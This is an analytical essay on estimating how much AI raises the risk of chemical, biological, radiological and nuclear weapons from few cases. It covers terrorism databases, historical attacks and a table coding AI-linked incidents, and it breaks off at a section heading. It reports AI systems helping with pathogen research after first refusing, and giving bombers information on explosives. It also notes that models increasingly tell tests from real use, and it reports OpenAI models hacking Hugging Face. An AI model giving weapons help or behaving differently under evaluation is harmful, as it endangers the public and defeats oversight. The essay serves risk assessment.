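# Assessing the Risk of AI and Weapons of Mass Destruction with Few Cases and Little Data

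## What is being assessed and why the record is thin

Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The list dates from 1948, when a United Nations commission named atomic explosives, weapons of radioactive material, and lethal chemical and biological weapons. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction* (1979), the commission also included future weapons of comparable destructive effect. Specialists often write CBRN instead, from the initials of the four types. Both terms are defined by the type of weapon, regardless of the number of casualties, so they cover a jar of ricin (a plant toxin) as well as a nuclear warhead. A count of "WMD incidents" therefore combines very unequal events.

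Artificial intelligence (AI) might make weapons of mass destruction (WMD) easier to get or more likely to be used. The systems concerned are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, along with specialised tools that predict or design proteins and other molecules. Ministers and companies' safety teams want to know how much these systems raise the risk. An insurer could estimate how much a new kind of wiring raises the risk of house fires by comparing houses that have it with houses that don't. Nobody can make a similar comparison for AI and WMD, because no publicly known mass-casualty attack with one of these weapons depended on AI, and there have been few such attacks without it. In *Revolution or Evolution?*, a year-long study for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Bajema and Zarka (2025) found few historical cases or robust datasets and judged much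 of the literature speculative.

### The terms of the question

A base rate is how often an event has happened in a defined population over a defined period. An insurer, for example, uses the number of fires per thousand houses per year. A base rate for WMD might be the number of deadly biological attacks per decade in one country.

A base rate alone can't show what AI contributes. The assessor also needs the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the AI. Uplift is how much more a person can do with AI than with the other means they would have had, such as a search engine. Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament*, describe a 2018 case in Cologne in which a supporter of Islamic State with no scientific background made small amounts of ricin. Contacts in Tunisia had sent him instructions through a messaging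 platform, and police arrested him before he could attack. In principle an AI system could have given him similar instructions. If one had, investigators would have found a chatbot at the centre of a WMD plot, yet the uplift might have been close to nil, because he already had willing helpers. For someone with no such contacts, the same chat transcript could reflect a great deal of uplift.

Nobody can observe how many extra attacks a given model will cause, so developers use a proxy measure, something they can measure instead, such as how well the model answers questions about laboratory work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Whether that result bears on attacks depends on what else is needed to turn a correct answer into a working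 weapon.

### Three questions under one name

"Does AI raise WMD risk?" runs together three questions, and evidence on one seldom helps with another.

One question is whether AI helps non-state actors such as terrorist groups, cults and individuals. They have to work in secret with limited resources, as Reinhold and colleagues point out, and may lack the expertise to make or handle toxic chemicals. Assessors therefore need to find out whether AI makes up for missing knowledge. Relevant evidence includes police files, records of what people have asked chatbots, and tests of whether beginners do better with a model than without one. There is also some evidence from conventional weapons. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes University of Cambridge research on Boko Haram militants who used several AI tools, partly to design explosive devices. The research suggests that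 a terrorist group will use chatbots for weapons work, but leaves open whether a chatbot would help the group with a pathogen or a nerve agent.

Tests on beginners are of almost no use for assessing how AI might help state programmes, because a state can already hire chemists and build laboratories. AI might offer a state speed, new agents or better cover. Reinhold and colleagues, for example, imagine a government that runs shell companies, ostensibly to develop drugs with AI, while it works on chemical weapons. They also note that the few grams or kilograms needed for an assassination leave little trace, whereas weapons for warfare require munitions, storage and trained troops, which inspectors can look for. Evidence on this would have to come from intelligence services, inspectors and export-control officials, who publish little.

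When AI is used in nuclear warning and command, the weapons already exist, and harm can occur without anyone intending it. The AI is part of the system a state uses to detect an attack and advise its leaders on how to respond. Reinhold and colleagues list unreliability, cyber threats and misaligned decision-making as hazards, with catastrophic escalation as the worst result. They observe that most discussion of AI in the nuclear field has been about this use, and much less has been about making weapons. Terrorism statistics do not apply to this risk, and the closest things to data are past false alarms and simulated crises.

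### Why there are so few cases

Attacks are rare. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. In the same article, Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that people who have the skills mostly don't want to use them this way. That is more reassuring about trained biologists than about AI. The worry that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has voiced is mainly about people who have the motive but lack the skill, and we can't estimate the number of such people by counting PhDs.

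Secrecy keeps some incidents out of the public record. Bengio and colleagues note that governments often classify the relevant data, particularly on the use of AI by states. Foiled plots may also never become public, and the AI companies hold the chat logs. Outsiders know that Anthropic has blocked attempts to use its models on pathogens, some of them apparently from state laboratories, because the company announced it, according to enikos.gr's Greek summary of a *New York Times* analysis. They don't know how many similar attempts other companies have seen and not disclosed. In an opinion essay, *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue that governments have the intelligence on hostile states and groups, companies have the data on suspicious users, and each lacks what the other has.

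The technology is also new. Bajema and Zarka date the public's access to sophisticated general-purpose models from 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. They caution that AI as a field goes back to the 1950s, and that industries and government agencies had by then used advanced machine learning for about a decade. But the case that worries people now, an untrained attacker with a knowledgeable AI assistant on a laptop, could hardly have arisen before ChatGPT. Such a case has had only about four years to happen and come to light. The anthrax letters and the 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo by the cult Aum Shinrikyo both came well before that period.

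Researchers withhold some of their findings because the findings are themselves hazardous. The drug developer Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, working with a Swiss federal laboratory and King's College London, ran a thought experiment in which a model built to find safe drugs instead proposed 40,000 toxic molecules. The team kept the data set private for security reasons, and Reinhold and colleagues point out that nobody else can therefore check how toxic the molecules really are. People have debated what the experiment means without seeing the data. Vijay Pande, a life sciences investor, objected that toxic molecules are easy to come by. The chemist Marc-Michael Blum, who wrote the compendium's chapter on chemical weapons, replies that a usable weapon needs both exceedingly high toxicity and the right physical properties, and that cold-war states stockpiled fewer than ten agents in significant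 quantities. But Blum grants that many actors would have little reason to seek new agents when the existing ones are toxic enough. Publishing the list might settle part of this dispute, but it would create the security risk the team wanted to avoid.

Even when an incident is known, the AI's contribution is hard to prove. In June 2026, Brazilian police arrested a man over his conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that he discussed killing his son and attacking others in those conversations, and they say he also searched for information about ricin. He denies any intent to harm his son, and prosecutors had filed no charges when Daily Pakistan published *Man arrested for Planning Son's Murder using ChatGPT*. OpenAI gave investigators details of the user's messages but not the chatbot's replies, so nobody can tell from that material whether the chatbot refused, repeated what any encyclopaedia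 contains, or gave real help. This isn't a WMD case, but the evidence problem would be the same in one.

Often there is even less evidence to go on. Cox Media Group's *Ohio man with prior terrorism conviction accused of possessing deadly toxin* (2026) reports a federal indictment over ricin and doesn't mention AI. Recording that case as "no AI" would invent a data point, so the correct entry is "unknown". In a biological attack, the attacker could be unknown too. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, as reported by Homeland Security Newswire, judges that the United States is still not fully ready to determine who was responsible for the next one. More incidents would not necessarily solve the problem. Cyberattacks are far more common, but Bengio and colleagues find that reports of them rarely provide enough evidence to attribute a trend to AI with confidence.

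The little evidence available goes out of date quickly. Reinhold and colleagues warn that a three-year research project followed by a year or two of implementation would be obsolete on completion. A finding about AI applies to particular models under particular safeguards, and it can later prove too reassuring or too alarming. A study in which an older model gave beginners no help is weak evidence about a stronger successor, while a study of a model without safeguards may overstate what the public version will do. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous capability.

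### What silence is worth

Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence that an AI agent (a system that carries out a chain of tasks by itself) has independently started a biological-weapons project, obtained materials, created a dangerous pathogen in unsupervised experiments or deployed one. This lack of evidence of harm is not evidence that no harm has occurred, and the article does not treat it as a reason to stop asking about the risk.

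The absence of known cases is stronger evidence for events that would be hard to hide. A mass-casualty attack is hard to miss, and investigators would search the attacker's devices, so the lack of any known attack of that kind that depended on AI is decent evidence that few or none have happened. The absence of known cases reveals very little about state programmes, because a state laboratory that used a model to speed up secret work might leave no public trace. Plots that police break up early fall in between, and whether AI use becomes known depends heavily on whether detectives read the chat histories and whether anybody publishes them. Evidence about past attacks is also a limited guide to future risk. If attacks normally come decades apart, a few years without one would be expected even if AI had made them somewhat more likely.

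Alarming predictions should be discounted in the same way. Jason Hausenloy, policy lead at the Center for AI Safety, told The Irish Times that he and his colleagues anticipate a shock in biology like those of 2026 in cybersecurity, potentially including "a real societal-scale bioweapon incident in the next year". The cybersecurity shocks did happen, and in July OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. But the prediction about biology relies on an analogy with hacking, and biology has physical obstacles that software lacks. The prediction is a reason to examine the risk more closely, but it doesn't add a case to the record.

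### The gaps that the International AI Safety Report names

The *International AI Safety Report* began after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Over 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. Its chapter on biological and chemical risks is the closest thing to an agreed list of gaps in what is known. Bengio and colleagues say the main gap is that tests can show what a model can do, but nobody has a reliable way to turn those results into a probability of harm. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes an example of this difficulty, in which high scores on a virology test and the results of a laboratory trial with novices supported different conclusions.

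Studies of how AI affects actual weapons development would fill this gap, but they are rare and expensive, and running or publishing one could inadvertently violate national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. Researchers therefore often study harmless stand-ins, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Some results are never published, and the rest vary in detail. Evaluations also tend to test one tool at a time, although a real project might combine several. For these reasons, Bengio and colleagues decline to say whether current evaluations under- or overestimate the risk. They also leave open whether AI mainly makes experts more efficient or lets novices do what they otherwise couldn't. This is probably the most important disagreement for the question of non-state actors, because there are so many more novices than experts.

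Chemical risks have had less attention than biological ones. Reinhold and colleagues find no real-life cases involving AI and chemical weapons, and report that knowledge still comes largely from thought experiments and small studies. Hersman and Nelson argue that work on pandemic viruses is a poor proxy for chemical weapons because the technical steps are entirely different. They also argue that a fixation on the lone attacker with a virus has led to the neglect of states and organised groups. They write as advocates, but their argument has some support in the record, since both Aum Shinrikyo and Islamic State produced chemical agents. Radiological and nuclear weapons get even less attention in the *International AI Safety Report*, which has no chapter on them.

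Policymakers therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

### What stands in for the missing cases

With few cases to study, assessors rely on substitutes. Attacks from before AI provide base rates, but those rates may no longer apply. Question sets and laboratory trials measure capability, usually on harmless tasks, while war games and old false alarms stand in for nuclear crises. Companies' reports of misuse cover only the attempts that someone caught and chose to disclose. Assessors also use expert judgement, as Bajema and Zarka did because they lacked cases. They interviewed and surveyed specialists in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, then held a workshop where experts from government, academia and industry worked through near-term scenarios.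 They concluded that AI's effect on WMD proliferation has so far been evolutionary rather than revolutionary. Many of their specialists advise governments and may know things that the public doesn't, but they had much the same short record of AI's effects to go on as everyone else.

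## Using the record of chemical, biological and nuclear attacks before AI

Attacks from before AI have an advantage over the other substitutes because the attackers really wanted to use these weapons. Estimating base rates from these attacks requires a list of incidents. The largest public one comes from the National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START), a research centre at the University of Maryland.

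### What START counts

START describes older lists as either very narrow or too thin on detail to be useful. It adds that most compilers treated every source as equally reliable and made little effort to check that an event had happened. Binder and Ackerman (2019) introduced START's replacement, Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-State Actors (POICN), in *Pick Your POICN*. It then contained 517 events from 1990 to 2017.

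START's *Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) database* includes an event only if someone acted deliberately and independently of any state, and if the event involved violence, planned violence or a threat of violence. A group that takes materials or training from a state still counts, as long as the state doesn't direct the operation. The motive must also be ideological, which excludes, for example, poisoning someone for an inheritance. Nobody needs to have been hurt, because the database covers failed attempts, plots and even "proto-plots" as well as attacks.

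In *Speaking Truth to Sources*, Ackerman and Pinson (2016) complained that event datasets rarely explain how credible their sources are, and they developed a way to score credibility. POICN's coders score credibility or uncertainty for each source, for the event as a whole and for 98 of the core variables. An analyst can therefore drop the weakly sourced events and check whether a conclusion still holds.

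START has since extended and renamed the database. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, reports 593 events from 1990 to 2024, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. The other 309, or 52%, were plots that ended earlier because the plotters gave up or the authorities intervened. Of the attacks and attempts, 83.5% involved chemicals and only 28 (9.9%) involved a biological agent. Since 2011, all the biological cases have used toxins such as ricin rather than living pathogens. The last radiological attack or attempt was in 2009. The nuclear entries, 3% of all events, are attempts to acquire material.

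The attacks are known to have killed 546 people over those 35 years, about 16 a year worldwide, and injured at least 5,845. Binder warns that the real figures are probably higher, since public sources give no usable death count for 28 of the attacks and no injury count for 38. The summary's figures for attacks with CBRN deaths are also inconsistent. It lists 65 such attacks and gives their share as 31.3%, but 65 out of 284 is 23%, and 31.3% would be 89 attacks.

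START's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search* lists its last update as 31 December 2024, but Binder's team collected events only up to June of that year, about a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. The counts therefore cover almost entirely the period before AI assistants. They can serve as a baseline but are unlikely to show an effect of AI.

### How the counts go wrong

START's staff work only from public material, without restricted government files or interviews with investigators, so their data omits plots that security services broke up quietly. Openness also varies by country, and one with closed courts and a cautious press will look safer than it is. Of the 541 individuals in START's separate database of perpetrators, 187 operated in the United States. Binder thinks this reflects the transparency of American courts more than a real concentration of perpetrators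 there.

Hoaxes, boasts and propaganda inflate the count if a compiler takes them at face value. In November 2001 Osama bin Laden told a Pakistani journalist that al-Qaeda had chemical and nuclear weapons as a deterrent. In his history of terrorists and WMD for CTC Sentinel (2026), Peter Bergen judges bin Laden's related claim to hold material for a nuclear bomb almost certainly false. Leitenberg (2018), in *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism*, dismisses all the reported al-Qaeda work on biological agents in Europe as spurious or trivial. Such stories can reach a database through dozens of newspapers that rely on the same official briefing, which makes one weak source look like many.

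A single source or a single group can also distort the totals. China has 24 events in the database, and 22 of them are 1998 incidents that the Chinese government attributed to one group. An analyst who distrusts that account and excludes them would have two events left. The surge of attacks in the early 1990s came mostly from Aum Shinrikyo, the one in 2007 from al-Qaeda in Iraq, and the peak of 2014 to 2017 from the Islamic State. Many of the 284 attacks came from a handful of organisations, so they are not all independent.

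The rules for which cases a database includes matter as much as the reporting. *Breaking taboos*, an article in the Journal of Peace Research, points out that START's Global Terrorism Database, a broader list, omits plots with these weapons. POICN includes such plots but omits ordinary criminals, who have done a good deal of harm. A trial START database of criminal cases, mainly from 2014 to 2023, has just 71 events but at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries. In the perpetrator database, twelve individuals each killed five or more people, 203 in total. All twelve had criminal motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. Lack of scientific training has therefore not been much of an obstacle to crude poisoning, and an AI tutor would have added little.

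*Contextual Factors Among Indiscriminate or Large Attacks on Food or Water Supplies* (Brainard and Hunter, 2016) lists poisonings back to 1946. Brainard and Hunter checked the validity of reports, which earlier compilers had not always clearly done. But they included only attacks that were indiscriminate or had more than four victims, so their totals can't simply be added to START's.

Some plots leave no trace. Binder counts 32 that the plotters themselves abandoned, and in 12 of these they went on to plan a conventional attack. He suspects, but cannot show, that many successful bombers and gunmen first considered a chemical or biological attack. If so, the database understates interest in these weapons and overstates the share of would-be users who ever carry out an attack with them.

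### Four cases and what each can show

Counts say nothing about why plots failed, and for that an analyst has to read individual cases.

Aum Shinrikyo had most of the resources that people assume terrorists lack. According to Bergen, the cult had tens of thousands of followers, hundreds of millions of dollars and recruits from among Japan's brightest graduates. It made sarin, a nerve agent, and released it on the crowded Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 13 people. Its biological work failed because, according to Leitenberg, the cult never had a strain of anthrax that could cause disease and its staff were not competent. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme and had trained in virology and veterinary medicine, told two senior colleagues that he had mastered a published laboratory technique in two weeks. A postdoctoral researcher in the Japanese laboratory that published the technique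 had failed at it for six months and then had to go to Paris for training. Endo's two colleagues, a metallurgist and a doctor, had no part in the biological work and were probably unable to correct him.

The case is good evidence that money, motive and degrees were not enough to make a biological weapon in the early 1990s. It is poor evidence for the same claim about chemical weapons, because the cult partly succeeded with them. Endo had already read the paper, so a chatbot that summarised it would not have helped him. A model that can diagnose failed experiments, as OpenAI's o3 appeared to do in the virology test that Bengio and colleagues cite, might have been more useful to him, though there is no way to test this.

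The anthrax letters of 2001 carried phrases such as "Death to America", which pointed towards jihadists, but the FBI eventually concluded that they were the work of one insider, Bruce Ivins, a researcher in the US government's own biodefence programme. Leitenberg regards the case as extremely important for judging what to expect, and complains that few public figures include it when they talk about terrorists. It fits Binder's finding that sophisticated biological work by non-state actors is extremely uncommon and confined to insiders. An insider like Ivins does not need AI to teach him. The attack killed five people, but Ivins posted small quantities to chosen addresses, so the death toll does not set an upper limit on what someone with his skills could do.

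The Islamic State shows what a group can do when it holds territory. It used chlorine from 2014 and sulphur mustard from 2015, the first successful production of a chemical warfare agent by a non-state group since Aum's sarin about 22 years earlier. It held Mosul, where people could work without interference, and it had the income to buy supplies. Even so, the mustard was of poor quality, and Leitenberg found no reported deaths from it. He also questions the incident counts. A private tally up to October 2017 listed 76 chemical incidents, 17 of them with mustard, but international inspectors had verified only a handful of the mustard cases. The reports came from the Syrian government and the Islamic State, which both had reasons to inflate them.

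Specialists disagree about how significant this was. Bergen calls the weapons crude and thinks the group could not create an effective programme despite its tens of thousands of fighters. Binder sees growing sophistication over four decades of chemical weapons use by insurgents. At least 122 of the 284 attacks in his data (43%) took place in or around an active insurgency, and he argues that researchers have wrongly lumped insurgents together with terrorists. The difference matters for any estimate about AI because an insurgent army with workshops resembles a small state, and evidence about an isolated beginner hardly applies to it.

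Only state programmes had time, money and legal cover. In *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, Cross and Carus (2025) count about two dozen countries with organised biological weapons programmes since 1900, with at most ten active at once, in the late 1970s. Most programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never possessed an effective weapon. The Soviet programme was the major exception and employed tens of thousands of people over more than six decades. Only Japan used biological weapons on a large scale, against China in the Second World War.

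This part of the record has the worst data. Cross and Carus recount that the Allies overestimated Germany's programme and seem to have had no idea of the extent of Japan's, and that US intelligence grossly underestimated the Soviet programme near the end of the Cold War. They say current methods largely cannot detect small covert programmes. An analyst should therefore read "about two dozen" as the number that became known.

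### Difficulty or lack of demand

There are two competing explanations for why so few people have used these weapons to kill on a large scale, and they lead to very different expectations about AI.

One explanation is that the weapons are hard to make. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argue that biological weapons take long periods of trial and error because living organisms evolve and react to how people handle them. They consider the skill this requires a greater barrier than obtaining materials, and reason that if development were simple, more states and terrorist groups would have had satisfactory results. Much of this skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and from colleagues, and which written instructions don't fully convey. Cross and Carus discuss the work of Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of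 past weapons programmes who has long argued that these weapons are difficult to develop and produce, and of Kathleen Vogel, who stresses the social setting in which scientists learn and apply a technology. James Revill and John Borrie add that a militarily useful weapon takes funding, facilities and an experienced organisation, which most non-state groups can't assemble.

Cross and Carus themselves put more weight on demand. They argue that governments gave up biological weapons, or never wanted them, mainly because the weapons have little military use. They treat the moral taboo as secondary, since states readily agree to give up weapons that seem useless. In several countries, influential scientists persuaded governments to start a programme before anyone had a clear military purpose for it. Cross and Carus also cite the absence of known use since the anthrax letters as evidence of weak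 demand. That claim is too strong if it includes small incidents, because START lists attacks or attempts with biological agents other than toxins as late as 2011, and toxin attacks after that.

Most of this is about states, but something similar may hold for terrorists, who can kill many people with guns and bombs. Bergen notes that Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group, killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub in 2016, about ten times as many as Ivins killed with anthrax. A group that depends on supporters also has reason to avoid a weapon whose effects might spread to them.

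A simple calculation shows why it matters which explanation is right. The expected number of successful attacks is the number of serious attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. An expected one success per decade could come from twenty attempts with a 5% chance each, or from two attempts with a 50% chance each. Now suppose AI removed every technical obstacle, so that every attempt succeeded. Successes per decade would rise from one to twenty in the first case, but only from one to two in the second. These numbers are invented, and no real AI removes every obstacle. Still, an effective AI assistant could make the old base rate badly misleading if difficulty kept attacks rare, whereas the base rate should be much more reliable if the cause was weak demand.

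It is unclear from these cases whether attacks have been rare because the weapons are hard to make or because few people want them. Aum and al-Qaeda wanted biological weapons and failed for lack of competent people, which suggests that difficulty matters. Al-Qaeda gave its biological work to a man whose experience was in routine medical tests, and the group never obtained a disease-causing strain of anthrax. But states that could overcome the technical problems mostly gave the weapons up, which suggests weak demand. The perpetrator database is little help because its education field is blank for 393 of the 541 people. Of the remaining 148, 54 had some postgraduate education, but that share is doubtful because journalists and courts probably report a doctorate more often than the lack of one.

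Low demand and technical difficulty also overlap as explanations. Generals saw little use in biological weapons partly because most programmes never produced a reliable one. Terrorists who know that a weapon is hard to make may never try, and the data don't distinguish them from people who don't want it. If AI made the weapons easier to make and more predictable, demand might rise as well. Cross and Carus reply that the life sciences have advanced enormously without a matching rise in state programmes. This is a fair point against the idea that technology alone creates demand, but it relies on a count of state programmes, and Cross and Carus themselves say intelligence services are bad at counting them.

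Their reply also applies better to biotechnology than to AI, because past advances in biotechnology mostly gave trained scientists better tools, whereas a chatbot might give other people some of that training. Cross and Carus call AI's effect on beginners and moderately skilled people "untested and unproven". They quote a Cambridge researcher who expects the effect to vary with the stage of the work and the users' existing skills, and who sees the move from design to physical testing as a significant bottleneck. The difficulty explanation therefore doesn't by itself imply that AI will have a large effect, since that depends on how much of the missing skill a model can supply.

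### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the set of past events that an analyst treats as similar enough to the event in question to supply a base rate, and there is no neutral way to choose one. Dividing Binder's counts for 1990 to 2024 by 35 years gives the following annual averages.

| Reference class | Count | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| All CBRN events, including plots | 593 | 16.9 |
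| Attacks and attempted attacks | 284 | 8.1 |
| Attacks and attempts outside insurgencies | at most 162 | at most 4.6 |
| Attacks and attempts in the United States | 49 | 1.4 |
| Attacks and attempts with a biological agent | 28 | 0.8 |

All five averages come from the same database, and the largest is about twenty times the smallest. The average is lower still for a narrower class, biological attacks in the United States that killed five or more people. There has been one since 1990, the anthrax letters, which makes about 0.03 a year. An official who asks how often attacks happen could correctly be told 17 times a year or once in 35 years, depending on which attacks are counted.

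The choice of baseline years also matters. The number of events has generally declined since about 2000, and 2017 was the last year with more than ten. A baseline starting in 2018 therefore has at most ten events a year, well below the long-run average of 17. This recent baseline seems better for detecting an effect of AI, because the long-run average includes the years when Aum and the Islamic State were at their height. But it also provides fewer events to work with, and counts for recent years may still rise as court cases become public. For attacks with living pathogens, the recent count is zero, so estimating their rate requires the statistical methods for events that haven't happened.

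An analyst could instead use all terrorism as the class, but that would estimate how likely a terrorist is to choose one of these weapons, which is a different question. Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian, in CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), report that guns and several types of bombs account for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. Vehicles, knives, arson and everything else make up the rest. If there had been 100,000 terrorist attacks since 1990, a round number used only for illustration, START's 284 would be about one in 350. This estimate is stable because the class is large, but the class includes tens of thousands of shootings and bombings by people who never considered a pathogen, so the estimate would hide a change among the few who do.

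If the reference class is plots, the base rate is the share that reach an attack or an attempt, which was 284 of 593 events, or 48%. This share varies widely by ideology, from 61% for cults to 35% for Islamists and 9% for the far right. The rate is useful for assessing AI risk because a good AI assistant's first visible effect might be that plots get further than they used to. It also depends heavily on policing, because it falls when police stop plots early and leaves out plots that nobody discovers.

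Byman and Subrahmanian prefer to look at how terrorists have adopted new technology in general. They find that most groups are conservative, because a new method that fails wastes scarce money and may expose the group. The September 11 attackers, for example, combined two old methods, hijacking and suicide attack. But groups often adopt tools that are already cheap and widespread, as the Islamic State did with social media. This record suggests that AI should spread among terrorists fairly quickly, and it appears to be doing so. The Cambridge study of Boko Haram drew on interviews with 27 former members, and Bergen reports that Islamic State members had trained Boko Haram militants in AI in person.

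But this pattern applies to chatbots, which are cheap, reliable and widely available, and not to biological weapons, which are none of these things. The history of adoption therefore supports a forecast that terrorists will use AI, but it is much weaker evidence about what they will use it for. Byman and Subrahmanian expect low-level attackers to become modestly more competent, but they don't expect a surge of sophisticated attacks. They make an exception for cults and nihilistic individuals who want mass death for its own sake. Such people have no supporters to lose, so the reasons that made other groups cautious don't apply to them. Aum is the main precedent, and an analyst who uses these attackers as the reference class has very few cases to count.

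No single reference class is reliable enough to use alone, because an estimate that holds up in only one class mostly reflects the choice of that class. A sensible procedure is to define the exact event first (who, which weapon, how many deaths, where and by when), then calculate rates from two or three classes and report how far apart they are.

### Whether old false alarms discredit the new one

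After Aum and the anthrax letters, several senior American figures predicted a mass-casualty attack with one of these weapons within five or ten years, but it didn't happen. In 2018, Leitenberg described the government's exercises of 1998 to 2005 as ranging from "very highly exaggerated to hysterical". Fear of terrorists with such weapons also helped lead the United States to invade Iraq in 2003. So a reader in 2026 may well conclude that the warnings about AI are exaggerated too.

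How far this inference holds depends on why the earlier warnings failed. Leitenberg attributes the failure to official risk models, which varied wind speed, temperature and humidity through millions of runs but always assumed that the attacker already had a high-quality agent. Nobody asked who could have made it. Warnings about AI deserve the same skepticism when they assume that a good answer from an AI leads directly to thousands of deaths. They deserve less when they address how the agent would be made, which is the step the old models skipped. The claim that AI might help people with that step could still be false, but the failure of the older forecasts doesn't show that it is.

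The failed forecasts also represent fewer independent mistakes than their number suggests. Many were made in the same few years in response to the same two events, and officials repeated each other's fears in a climate of apprehension that Leitenberg says "essentially fed on itself". Officials have also underestimated threats, and a rule of ignoring alarms would have done badly in at least two cases. Bergen recalls that in 2001 senior members of the Bush administration discounted a stream of CIA warnings about al-Qaeda, and Western intelligence missed most of the Soviet biological programme.

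Bergen thinks AI may be different, partly because industry leaders, rather than politicians, are raising the alarm this time. That reason is weak because the executives know their models but have no special knowledge of terrorists, and warning about a product's power can also advertise it. His better argument is about the technology itself. In August 2026, Stanford University scientists announced that they had made 16 new viruses designed by an AI program. The viruses were not pathogens, and Bergen grants that such work is highly complex and needs special laboratories.

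Reassuring forecasts can also become outdated. In 2024 Lentzos and colleagues judged that AI in its current form was unlikely to increase the use of biological weapons in the next few years, and no public case has contradicted them. But they based this partly on a British intelligence assessment from July 2023 that compared AI to an extremely junior analyst. That comparison is now out of date, so anyone relying on their forecast today would have to base it on their point about the unpredictability of living organisms, which still holds.

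## Deciding whether an incident counts as an AI case

To find out whether AI has changed the old base rates, an analyst has to count recent incidents that involved AI, and the total depends on how the analyst defines an AI case. Broadly defined, an AI case is a real incident in which someone used AI in seeking, making or using a WMD. Most of these terms are open to dispute. For example, "used" could include a request that a chatbot refused, and "seeking" could include the work of a virologist whose aims are unknown. START's coding rules don't settle these questions, because START wrote them to identify ideological violence by non-state actors, not to measure what a tool contributed.

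### Six questions for each incident

A single yes-or-no label leaves out too much, so a coder does better to answer six questions separately, allowing "unknown" as an answer to each.

1. Who acted? The coder records whether it was a state body, an organised group or an individual, what training they had and who else was helping them.
2. Did they intend a weapon, and of which type? Much of biology is dual use, meaning that people can use it for both peaceful and harmful ends, so the subject of the research can't answer this question by itself.
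3. What did the AI do? The answers run from refusing, through repeating public information or tidying someone's prose, to designing something or working out why a test failed.
4. What would have happened without it? The comparison is with the search engines, manuals and colleagues that the person actually had.
5. What resulted? A plan, a quantity of material, a failed test and a mass poisoning are different outcomes.
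6. Who verified the account? Evidence that a defence lawyer has challenged in court is worth more than a company's summary of its own logs.

When the evidence includes a chatbot, people tend to skip the third and fourth questions. According to the Inquirer's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?*, the man suspected of starting the Pacific Palisades fire in 2025 had used ChatGPT to make images of burning cities and had asked it about legal responsibility for a fire. A careless compiler of a database would list this as AI-assisted arson, although neither use would help anybody start a fire. It is just as easy to forget to ask what would have happened without the chatbot. The Hitavada's *NIA chargesheet reveals abuse of AI platform for ‘terror engineering’* describes charges over a car bombing in India that killed 11 people. One of the accused allegedly used both YouTube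 and ChatGPT for help building a rocket, while another, who had researched such devices, gave guidance. Without ChatGPT, the group would still have had the videos and that guidance.

### Ten entries

Six of the ten entries below come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on activity the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of these are biological and the sixth is a missile project in Yemen. The other four entries are a ricin plot in Gujarat, India, interviews with former members of Boko Haram, and the 2025 bombings in Las Vegas and Palm Springs.

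| Entry | Who acted | WMD intended? | What the AI did | Without the AI | Result | Who verified it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Virologists, for work at a military institute | Unknown | Refused the first requests; later helped edit write-ups | Unknown | Research continued | The company alone |
| Avian influenza | A researcher at a credible institution | Unknown | Helped with planning, data analysis and writing | Little different, by the company's estimate | A plan at a very early stage | The company alone |
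| Orthopoxviruses | A user writing for a state-associated laboratory | Unknown | Drafted a whole grant application | Unknown, probably slower | A grant application | The company alone |
| Venom peptides | A state-supported researcher | Unknown; stated aim was medicines | Helped build a catalogue and design software | Unknown | Catalogue and software | The company alone |
| Toxin redesign | A researcher in a national programme | Unknown; mostly presented as medical | Helped with computer designs and progress reports | Unknown | Designs on a computer | The company alone |
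| Yemen missiles | A weapons cell | None shown; missiles clearly intended | Wrote guidance software | Unknown, probably slower | A rocket test that apparently failed | The company alone |
| Gujarat ricin plot | A doctor and two others, with foreign handlers | Yes, allegedly | Nothing documented | Not applicable | No attack | Indian investigators |
| Boko Haram | Two organised factions | No, so far | Advised on attacks, explosives and logistics | Unknown; other sources existed | Use in operations, by members' accounts | One researcher, from testimony |
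| Las Vegas bombing | One man | No | Gave information for a device, according to police | Unknown | Explosion | Police |
| Palm Springs bombing | One bomber | No | Gave information on explosives, according to investigators | Unknown | Explosion | Federal investigators |

The rows cover different amounts of activity. The Boko Haram row summarises a study of two armed factions over an unknown number of operations. The chikungunya row started with one grant application, but Anthropic's investigators then found a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists. A coder could count the whole platform as one case or each project as a separate case, and should decide which before counting.

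### What Anthropic saw and what it withheld

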